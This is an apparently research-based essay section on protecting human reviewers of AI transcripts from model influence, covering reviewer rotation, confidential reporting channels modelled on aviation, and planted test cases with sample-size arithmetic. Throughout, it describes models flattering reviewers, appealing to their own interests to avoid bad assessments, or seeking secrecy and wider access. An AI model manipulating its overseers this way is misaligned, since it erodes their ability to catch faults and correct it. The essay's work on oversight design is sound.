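The best evidence that newcomers see more comes from restaurant inspections in Florida. After adjusting for how strict each inspector was, Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that new inspectors reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than returning inspectors did on their second visit. Inspectors probably pay more attention the first time. Jin and Lee ruled out capture, in which an overseer's judgement drifts towards the interests of whoever is overseen.

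That is encouraging for AI reviewers, whose attention also slips. But if the gain depends on a first visit, it will be brief, and a company would have to keep rotating people to maintain it. A dirty kitchen is still there when the next inspector arrives, whereas a new reviewer normally reads new transcripts. The new reviewer may notice a recurring fault, but will not correct a bad approval from last month unless somebody hands over the old case.

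Restaurants also adjusted to what each inspector cared about. A model without memory can't do this, but training on reviewers' ratings could have a similar effect by reinforcing faults that a settled group tends to overlook. Rotating reviewers would at least make the group's blind spots less constant.

Auditing offers a larger test, with a less encouraging result. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over to another partner after five years. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, uses regulators' data from 2008 to 2014, covering 3,300 clients and 2,385 compulsory rotations according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, it found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. Hours of work rose after a rotation and later fell, which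 suggests that new partners had to learn what their predecessors knew. An earlier version of the paper reports that unplanned early changes of partner were more disruptive than scheduled ones.

Long tenure may still be harmful. The law requires partners to rotate after five years, so the study couldn't test how their judgement would change after ten. Gipper told CFO Dive that incoming partners shadow outgoing ones before the handover, and that this may be one reason rotation had so little effect. Shadowing preserves knowledge, but it may also pass on the predecessor's assumptions. A new AI reviewer who spends a month beside a colleague who trusts the model may learn to trust it too. The newcomer could avoid some of this by judging a batch of the colleague's old cases before they talk.

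### Knowing that a successor will look

The strongest field evidence for rotation concerns people who have not yet been rotated. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) uses the internal records of a multinational bank in Argentina, covering 100 loan officers and 1,248 firms. Each month, an officer rated each borrower's risk from 1 to 5. The same officer had recommended how much to lend, so a bad rating reflected on their own work. The bank's policy was to give each borrower a new officer after three years.

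During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic than those that other banks gave the same firms. After controlling for the other banks' ratings, the researchers found that firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1 at the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely at the end of the third, when officers were about to move. The ratings became more accurate even for borrowers who stayed with the same officer, so the prospect of a successor seems to have been enough to improve them. Computer-generated ratings based on the firms' accounts did not show this pattern.

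Officers had good reason to report bad news themselves before they left. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed 15 per cent fewer firms, but the damage to an officer's career was two to four times as great if a successor exposed the bad news. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their reporting.

A reviewer who has passed several doubtful transcripts might admit it if they know a successor will reread them. But this works only if the reviewer already has doubts. A reviewer whom a model has fully persuaded sees nothing to admit. The prospect of a successor could at most encourage that reviewer to check more carefully.

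A state-owned bank in India, which also moved its officers after about three years, had nearly the opposite result. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied its one-year crop loans in *Costs of Job Rotation*. The farmers kept no accounts, so officers relied on impressions that nobody could check later, such as whether a borrower seemed honest. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 per cent more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18 per cent for the last three months and 22 per cent for the final month. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that officers took less care over loans that would fall due after they left, and that their successors may have neglected those loans too.

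Yet officers at the Indian bank also became less willing to lend to farmers who had defaulted before as the end of a term approached. A past default was on record, where a successor could find it. So rotation seems to make people more careful about whatever their successors can check and less careful about the rest.

If a reviewer marks an AI transcript "safe" and writes nothing else, their successor is in the same position as the Indian officers. A record of what the reviewer checked and why they were satisfied would be closer to the Argentine files. The company would also have to keep the transcripts and logs, and have the successor reread a random sample that includes some from the predecessor's last few weeks. It might also help if reviewers didn't know exactly when they would be moved. Among the Indian loans that changed hands, those from officers who left on schedule defaulted more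 often than those from officers the bank moved early. Bhowal and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because they did not know why the bank had moved those officers early.

### What happens to rotation rules in practice

Capture also worries bank regulators, because their examiners may spend years inside one bank. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) guards against it. Its report, *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), found that the OCC's rotation rule covered only 23.2 per cent of the staff who supervised large banks. The official in charge of supervising a large bank had to move to another bank every five years. Team leads could stay for ten years, then "rotate" to a different subject at the same bank for another ten.

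OCC used only two indicators to judge its risk of capture, the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners had rotated on time. The second indicator measures compliance with the rotation rule, so a good result would not show that rotation works. OCC also let teams leave their internal deliberations unrecorded and required them to delete drafts of key documents. A new examiner could therefore read a conclusion without seeing how the previous examiner had reached it, which weakens the check that worked in Argentina. GAO asked for fuller records, but OCC refused, partly because keeping them would take time away from supervision.

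After interviewing 109 examiners from the federal banking agencies, GAO (2024) recommended that another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), rotate the case managers who oversee large banks. The FDIC disagreed. GAO repeated the recommendation in 2026, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Several examiners had described managers who overruled their assessments without consulting them or giving adequate reasons. Capture could explain this, but managers also overrule people for other reasons, and nobody compared managers who rotated with managers who did not.

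The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has struggled for decades to enforce its own rule on rotating inspectors. Since 1978 it has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and it planned to relocate them at least every five years. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* found that the agency had not enforced the plan, because each move would cost an inspector an average of $7,700 and many might resign. By 2022 the limit was seven years, according to the NRC fact sheet *Resident Inspector Program*. The agency also required inspectors to disclose existing relationships with plant staff and discouraged them from socialising with plant employees.

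*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commission raised the limit to ten years in September 2025 because it still could not fill the posts. Commissioner Christopher Hanson supported the change, writing in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) that having to move at least every seven years made it hard to find and keep inspectors.

The NRC's history is good evidence of the problems rotation causes, but it does not show whether inspectors who stay for ten years miss more than those who stay for five. People who review AI systems would not have to move house, so they would avoid the expense that caused most of the NRC's problems. A shortage of qualified people could still lead a company to lengthen its tours gradually, through exceptions that are each reasonable.

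### Another model or another job

A company can rotate reviewers to a different model or take them off review work altogether. Reviewers who move to another model keep general skills, such as reading logs and spotting unsupported claims. The move also ends their acquaintance with the old model, if the new one is different enough. Two models from the same developer may share much of their training and manner, so a reviewer who has grown fond of one could grow fond of the other within days. Reviewers would also keep their beliefs about AI in general, like those that the warm chatbots encouraged in the British trial.

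Leaving review work would interrupt both attachment to the model and habits of deference, but the company would lose a trained reviewer while that person is away. The move also may not end contact with the model. At a company whose staff use its models all day, a reviewer who transfers to software engineering could talk to the model more than before. Designing tests or working on raw action logs would come closer to a real break and still use what the reviewer has learned.

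If reviewers have grown attached to a particular model, moving them to another developer's model or a very different one should be enough. If they have stopped checking, they will probably carry the habit to the next model, so moving them to different work is the better remedy.

### How long a tour should last

Every rotation replaces someone who knows the model with someone who does not. Suppose that a new reviewer catches 60 per cent of the faults in a model's work, improves evenly to 95 per cent over eight weeks, and then stays there. The average for those eight weeks is 77.5 per cent. Over a 12-week tour the reviewer catches

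(8 × 77.5 + 4 × 95) ÷ 12 = 83 per cent,

and over a 52-week tour

(8 × 77.5 + 44 × 95) ÷ 52 = 92 per cent.

Changing reviewers every 12 weeks therefore loses about nine percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger average loss from influence.

That would take a strong effect. If influence lowers detection by the same amount each week, the two tours give equal average detection at a loss of about 0.45 percentage points a week. At that rate, a reviewer who would otherwise catch 95 per cent of faults would catch 72 per cent by the end of a year. The table shows average detection for several rates of loss, assuming that each new reviewer starts free of influence. The figures are all invented, because nobody has measured either the learning or the loss.

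| Detection lost to influence each week | 12-week tour | 26-week tour | 52-week tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.25 points | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.5 points | 80% | 83% | 79% |
| 1 point | 77% | 77% | 66% |

In every row, a half-year tour is the best of the three or within three points of the best, so a company that does not know how fast influence builds up would risk little by choosing it. This depends on reviewers learning quickly. If they needed 26 weeks to reach 95 per cent, a half-year tour would average only 77.5 per cent even with no influence, and a full-year tour would average 86 per cent.

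Handovers and model updates both affect the trade-off between rotating reviewers and keeping them in post. A handover period spares the newcomer some early mistakes but takes up two people's time. The NRC (2026) normally allows about three months of overlap between resident inspectors, which is a small part of a ten-year posting but would fill an entire 12-week one. New model versions make some of a reviewer's knowledge out of date. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months, so a reviewer on a year-long tour may have to relearn part of the job at least once, which reduces the advantage of staying.

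### Two weeks away

Compulsory leave, such as the two weeks a year that the Federal Reserve recommends for bank staff in sensitive posts, is a much less disruptive form of rotation. At the hypothetical company with 25 reviewers, covering two weeks for each would take 50 weeks of work a year, or about one extra person. If that person were a complete beginner on the same learning curve, average detection over the year would fall by about one point, compared with nine for 12-week tours. Most reviewers take holidays anyway, so the main change would be having someone else do their work while they are away instead of letting it wait.

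Leave would not expose influence the way it exposes fraud, because an influenced reviewer, unlike an embezzler, has nothing to keep hiding. The files will look orderly to the stand-in, so the benefit has to come from the stand-in's own judgement of the queue and of some recent approvals. Two weeks away might not end the influence either, since a chatbot's covert praise of social media still had an effect after three weeks.

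The NRC has a similar rule for its resident inspectors, who must spend at least one week a year inspecting at another site "to enhance objectivity". The equivalent for an AI reviewer would be a week reviewing another company's model, or an older one with well-known faults. Unlike a holiday, this would give the reviewer something to compare with the usual model. It would probably help someone who has forgotten what a bad transcript looks like more than someone who has grown fond of the model.

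### People who know the model well

The best argument against rotation is that a reviewer who knows a model well may be the first to notice that it has changed. Someone who has read its work for six months might notice within a day that its confident summaries used to list uncertainties, or that it has begun to skip a test it always ran, while a newcomer would have no basis for comparison. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview gives this some support, because the model's worst behaviours came to light only through longer use. But longer use also involved more people and more varied tasks, so the discoveries can't be credited to familiarity alone.

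Experience is also hard to rebuild. When the NRC (1997) weighed objectivity against continuity of expertise, its resident inspectors were already less experienced than in the past, and more of them had left the programme in each of the previous four years. A company that rotated its reviewers too often could end up with a team that is impartial but lacks expertise.

Familiarity with a model helps reviewers most in noticing sudden changes. If the model's summaries become slightly less candid with each version, a reviewer who sees them every day may adjust without noticing, and a newcomer who compares them with the written standard may be more likely to spot the change. A team needs both experienced and new reviewers. With 25 reviewers on 50-week tours and staggered starting dates, one person would leave every two weeks, and the average reviewer would have been in post for about six months.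 Replacing everyone together would be easier to organise, but the team would lose all its experience with the model.

A company could also let its most experienced reviewers keep working with the model and rotate only the power to approve. After a year, a reviewer would stop giving verdicts and become an adviser, whom newer colleagues could ask whether some behaviour was normal. The adviser might by then be too fond of the model, and could mislead a newcomer by saying "it always does that". Newcomers should therefore record a verdict before they ask, and check the logs again after hearing the adviser's answer.

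## Whether influenced reviewers can be found through reports and tests

Rotation and second reviewers limit the harm a model can do even if nobody knows whom it has influenced. A company would still want to identify those people so that it can recheck their decisions. It can wait for reports, or it can test reviewers with planted cases.

A reviewer might report that a model tried to influence them, that a colleague seems influenced by one, or that the company is ignoring a problem. A single hotline would handle these reports poorly, because each kind can be acted on by different people and carries different risks for the reporter.

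| What the reviewer reports | Who should receive it | Most important protection |
|---|---|---|
| A model tried to influence me | Staff who can examine the model and recheck the reviewer's cases | No penalty for the reviewer's own honest mistakes |
| A colleague seems influenced | Someone outside the colleague's line of management who can have the cases reread | Confidentiality for the reporter, no penalty for the colleague |
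| The company is ignoring a problem | The board or a public authority | Legal protection against dismissal and other retaliation |

### Reporting a model's attempt

Americans with security clearances must already report attempts by people to obtain secrets through elicitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement (Security Executive Agent, 2017). The report must give the date, the method of contact and the type of information sought. Clearance holders need not report casual public contact, and they update a report on a continuing relationship only if the relationship changes significantly.

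Those limits would suit reviewers, who talk to models all day. A reviewer could report a model that asked for secrecy or wider access, or that appealed to its own interests to avoid a bad assessment. Reviewers could also report changing their own verdict without new evidence. The report would include the transcript and the verdicts before and after.

Copying the directive's penalties would be a mistake. Cleared staff can lose their clearance for failing to report. That makes some sense when they know a stranger asked them for secrets, but a reviewer may not notice that a model has influenced them.

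Aviation regulators have had more success by protecting people who admit mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explained that many near misses might go unreported because those involved feared punishment by the agency. For one year, the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near miss. In 1975 it launched a broader reporting programme, again with a limited promise not to punish, but pilots and controllers were unwilling to confess to the agency that policed them. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), they also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they gave it for an earlier study.

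In April 1976 the FAA transferred the job of receiving reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System soon received more than 5,000 reports a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected. NASA's neutrality was not the only reason for the high number of reports, because the FAA also persuaded the main pilots' and controllers' organisations to support the system.

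NASA's analysts may telephone a reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the people involved and send back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped as proof of filing. Under the current rules, in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency does not ask for these reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension on a reporter who meets four conditions:

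- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

Counting the ten days from when the person learns of the mistake would especially help reviewers, who might realise only weeks later that a model's output had persuaded them to approve something.

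In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed the system, distinguishes the promise not to use a report against its writer from the waiver of penalties. Reynard considered the promise essential but thought a reporting system might succeed without the waiver. The FAA came close to testing this in 1979, when its head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver. Bond complained that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA had completed 324. Aviation groups warned that people would stop filing reports. Under the eventual compromise, the waiver protected only the person who filed a report, where previously it had protected everyone involved in the incident.

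People kept filing reports after the change. The system had received about 16,000 by early 1979 and more than 297,000 by the time it was 19 years old, an average of roughly 17,000 a year between those dates. These figures suggest that a fairly narrow waiver is enough. They don't show that a waiver is unnecessary, because air traffic grew over that period and reporters still had some protection from penalties.

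The clearest evidence for confidentiality comes from Denmark. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. Christensen (2007), in a presentation for the authority, says that it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory but confidential and free of penalties, and according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, it also made breaking that confidentiality an offence. Dekker and Laursen write that every system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge increase in reports. The fall by half so soon after the disclosures is hard to attribute to chance, but none of this evidence comes from a randomised trial, and more reports do not necessarily mean safer flying.

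An AI company could send reports of attempted influence to a team that has no part in release decisions. An outside body serving several companies would be better, because in a team of 25 a report about a particular transcript is easy to trace to its writer. NASA avoids this problem by collecting reports from all of American aviation.

The company would also need to keep the reports away from its models, which is a problem aviation never had. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions when it asked the model to check a safety assessment. A model that could read reviewers' reports, or was later trained on them, might learn which attempts at influence people notice. But reviewers should hear what came of their reports. NASA sends each reporter a thank-you letter and its safety bulletin, and Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

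### Reporting a colleague

Co-workers are well placed to notice a change in someone, but they seldom report it. For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 US agencies, held discussions with supervisors and staff, and reviewed earlier research. One study they reviewed covered 864 cases in which people lost their clearances. Co-workers supplied about 1 per cent or less of the damaging information. Supervisors supplied 13 per cent in the armed forces and 4 or 5 per cent among civilians and contractors, while the people under investigation supplied 16 to 19 per cent themselves.

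Co-workers might have had nothing to report, since they wouldn't necessarily know about a colleague's debts. In some cases, though, they did know something. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a US Navy spy, saw him copying from a sensitive communications line and knew he took classified papers home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and none of them reported it before his arrest.

In one survey, four-fifths of the public said they would report a co-worker who broke security rules. The staff Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed also said they would report a real threat, but they were unsure what counted as one. They feared harming a colleague over a private problem and facing repercussions themselves. "You don't want to play God," one supervisor said. Axelrod and Forster (2015) cite a study of nurses in which 40 per cent of those who had seen unethical behaviour admitted not reporting it.

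Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list of serious behaviours that staff must report, confidentiality for those who asked for it, and help instead of punishment for lesser problems. US intelligence officials now publish such a list, and ODNI's *Personnel Security* page describes the behaviours on it as requiring "little or no speculation". The recommendations are sensible, but they rest on what staff said would help. Wood and Marshall-Mies did not test whether any of the recommendations increased reporting, and they noted that the Defense Department had no system for counting reports.

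People don't report vague, personal matters such as a colleague's suspected influence by a model. "She has become too fond of the model" sounds petty, and may be unfair to someone who has simply concluded that the model is good. A company could put some observable acts on its list of things to report, such as talking to a model outside assigned sessions, deleting a record of a fault, or pressing a colleague to withdraw a refusal.

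When the signs are less definite, reviewers would find it easier to report a decision than a person. Any reviewer could ask for a second look at a puzzling verdict without explaining why they thought it was wrong. The company would have someone reread that case along with several others chosen at random, so that the request would not stand out. If the rereader found nothing wrong, nobody would have accused anyone. If several of one person's approvals turned out to be wrong, the company would have better evidence than a colleague's impression.

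A reviewer may also want a colleague to speak up. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy quoted by Wood and Marshall-Mies, said he would have stopped, at least for a while, if a colleague had spoken to his supervisor. Carney had an interest in sharing the blame, but a reviewer who has done nothing wrong has much less to lose than a spy when a colleague speaks up.

### When the company ignores the problem

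California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents". Many reviewers on a company's staff should qualify. An engineer who only uses the model at work probably does not, and neither do contractors.

Those employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to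 the person who made the report.

A suspicion that a model has swayed a colleague would rarely meet that test. It might if the colleague's approvals had led the company to misstate a catastrophic risk or to depart from the safety framework that the act makes it publish. A report about the model's own behavior is more likely to qualify. The act's critical safety incidents include a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Flattery that made a reviewer a little more lenient would fall well short of that definition. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, so a reviewer who knew that the company had concealed one could report a breach of the law.

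European law protects more people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and protects people who turn out to be wrong if they had reasonable grounds for their belief. Organisations with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also report directly to the authorities, including the EU's AI Office. But the report must still concern a breach, and having an influenced employee is not a breach in itself. A company that knowingly relied on a compromised assessment might be in breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

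Company policies leave much the same gap. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns bars retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. Both are designed mainly for reports of broken laws or company rules, but an influenced reviewer may have followed every rule. A company could fix this by also protecting staff who report in good faith that a model may have affected someone's judgement, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Contractors would need the same promise in their contracts, since many work for outside vendors and may fear losing the assignment.

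### What people cannot report

All these channels depend on somebody noticing the influence. Most people in the experiment on manipulated purchases did not, and if reviewers were no better at it, most influence would go unreported even in a company where everyone felt safe to speak. Awareness training might help a little. An exit interview would come too late and would rely on the same person who had failed to notice.

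Airports test screeners' vigilance without relying on what the screeners know about themselves. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, they see a message that the threat was false and check the bag again without it. If the screener lets the bag through, they see a message that they missed a test image. The software records each result, which over time gives the airport a detection rate for each screener.

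A screener's detection rate can be misleading. A screener who has seen the same pictures many times may recognise the picture instead of spotting the weapon. The library also won't include a new kind of bomb, so the rate doesn't measure whether a screener would spot one. Two equally good screeners can get different scores if they see different images, because a knife lying flat in an empty bag is easier to find than one seen edge-on among cables. A screener may also have a high detection rate only because they stop half of all bags.

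Test images change the job as well, because they make threats more common. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Frequent tests should therefore keep people more alert, which is useful, but their test scores will then overstate how well they would do if the tests stopped.

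### Planted cases for reviewers

The company could test reviewers by altering one fact in a real transcript, the equivalent of putting a false gun in a real bag. It could take a record in which a model ran a test and reported that it passed, then change the log to show that the test failed, leaving the model's summary as it was. A reviewer who trusted the model instead of checking its summary against the log would miss the discrepancy. If the company planted commands to test people who approve an agent's actions, it would need software to stop those commands from running when approved. It would also have to remove planted cases before using reviewers' verdicts to train a model or judge its safety.

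The planted cases must also include sound ones, as in the experiment on long contact described earlier, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Reviewers would know that the company plants cases but not which ones. They would get their results in batches some weeks later, so that finding one planted case would not tempt them to relax for the rest of the day.

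A low score could mean that someone was never very good at the job, so the company should compare each reviewer's scores with their own past scores. It should also have them review two models, one they know well and one that is new to them, with the same sorts of fault planted in both. If their detection rate falls on both models, the most likely cause is fatigue or overwork. If it falls only on the familiar one, the reviewer has probably come to trust that model too much. The cause could be the model's charm or its long record of good work, and the company can't tell which from the scores.

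### How many planted cases it takes

Suppose a reviewer used to catch 90 per cent of planted faults, and the company wants to know whether the rate has dropped to 80 per cent. With 20 planted faults, such a drop would lower the expected number caught from 18 to 16. But a reviewer whose rate hasn't changed will catch 16 or fewer about 13 per cent of the time by chance, and one whose rate has dropped will still catch 18 or more about 21 per cent of the time.

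A standard formula gives the number of planted faults needed in each period, before and after:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to one comparison in 20, counting apparent improvements as well as declines. The 0.84 gives the company a four-in-five chance of detecting a real drop of this size. The next table shows how long the hypothetical company, where 25 reviewers each read 48 transcripts a day, would take to reach 196.

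| Share of transcripts with a planted fault | Planted faults per reviewer per day | Working days for one reviewer | Working days for all 25 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48 | 409 | 17 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 205 | 9 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 82 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 41 | 2 |

Even if one transcript in 20 contained a planted fault, the company would need about four months of results before the suspected change and another four months after it to judge one person. Reviewing the planted faults would take the time of one to two extra reviewers, and adding an equal number of planted sound cases would double that. A drop from 90 to 50 per cent would show up much sooner, after about 17 planted faults in each period by the same formula, though it is only approximate for such small numbers. Planted cases can therefore catch a collapse in one person's judgement fairly quickly, but not a gradual decline.

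Pooling the team's results is much faster, but it can miss a change in one reviewer. The company could find out within days if everyone's detection rate fell by ten points, but the same fall in only one reviewer's rate would lower the team's average by 0.4 points, and nobody would notice. Pooling also needs many different cases, because if all 25 reviewers judged the same planted fault, an unusually easy one would raise all their scores at once.

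Comparing a familiar model with a new one takes even more cases. To detect a ten-point drop that affects only the familiar model, the company would need about 340 planted faults for each model in each period, or about 1,350 in total. If one transcript in 20 were planted, a single reviewer would take more than two years to get through them, and the whole team would take about 23 working days.

### What to do about a falling score

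A reviewer's score may fall because they are tired, because the company has given them harder transcripts, or by chance. At the error rate in the formula, a reviewer whose performance hasn't changed will appear to have declined in about one comparison in 40. If the company checked 25 reviewers four times a year, it would wrongly flag two or three a year.

Penalties would therefore fall partly on reviewers who were unlucky or exhausted. They would also spoil the test, since reviewers afraid for their jobs would reject anything doubtful and warn each other about planted cases. And they would discourage reporting, because a reviewer who suspected that a model was influencing them would have good reason to keep quiet if admitting it could lead someone to look more closely at their scores.

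The FAA's arrangement is a better example to follow, since the agency can record an inadvertent violation without punishing the person who reports it. An AI company could have individual scores held by someone who does not set pay or promotions. If a reviewer's scores fell, that person would ask about workload, have a colleague reread some of the reviewer's recent approvals, and offer the reviewer a period monitoring a different model. As in aviation, the protection would not cover deliberate acts, such as approving cases without opening them. A reviewer whose scores stayed low after rest and retraining might have to stop approving high-stakes cases, but that decision would be based on their performance, and nobody would have to prove how a model had affected them.

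The pooled scores are less awkward to use because they don't single anyone out. If the whole team began to miss faults in one model's work while catching them as reliably as before in another's, the company would have reason to investigate the model and reread what the team had recently approved.
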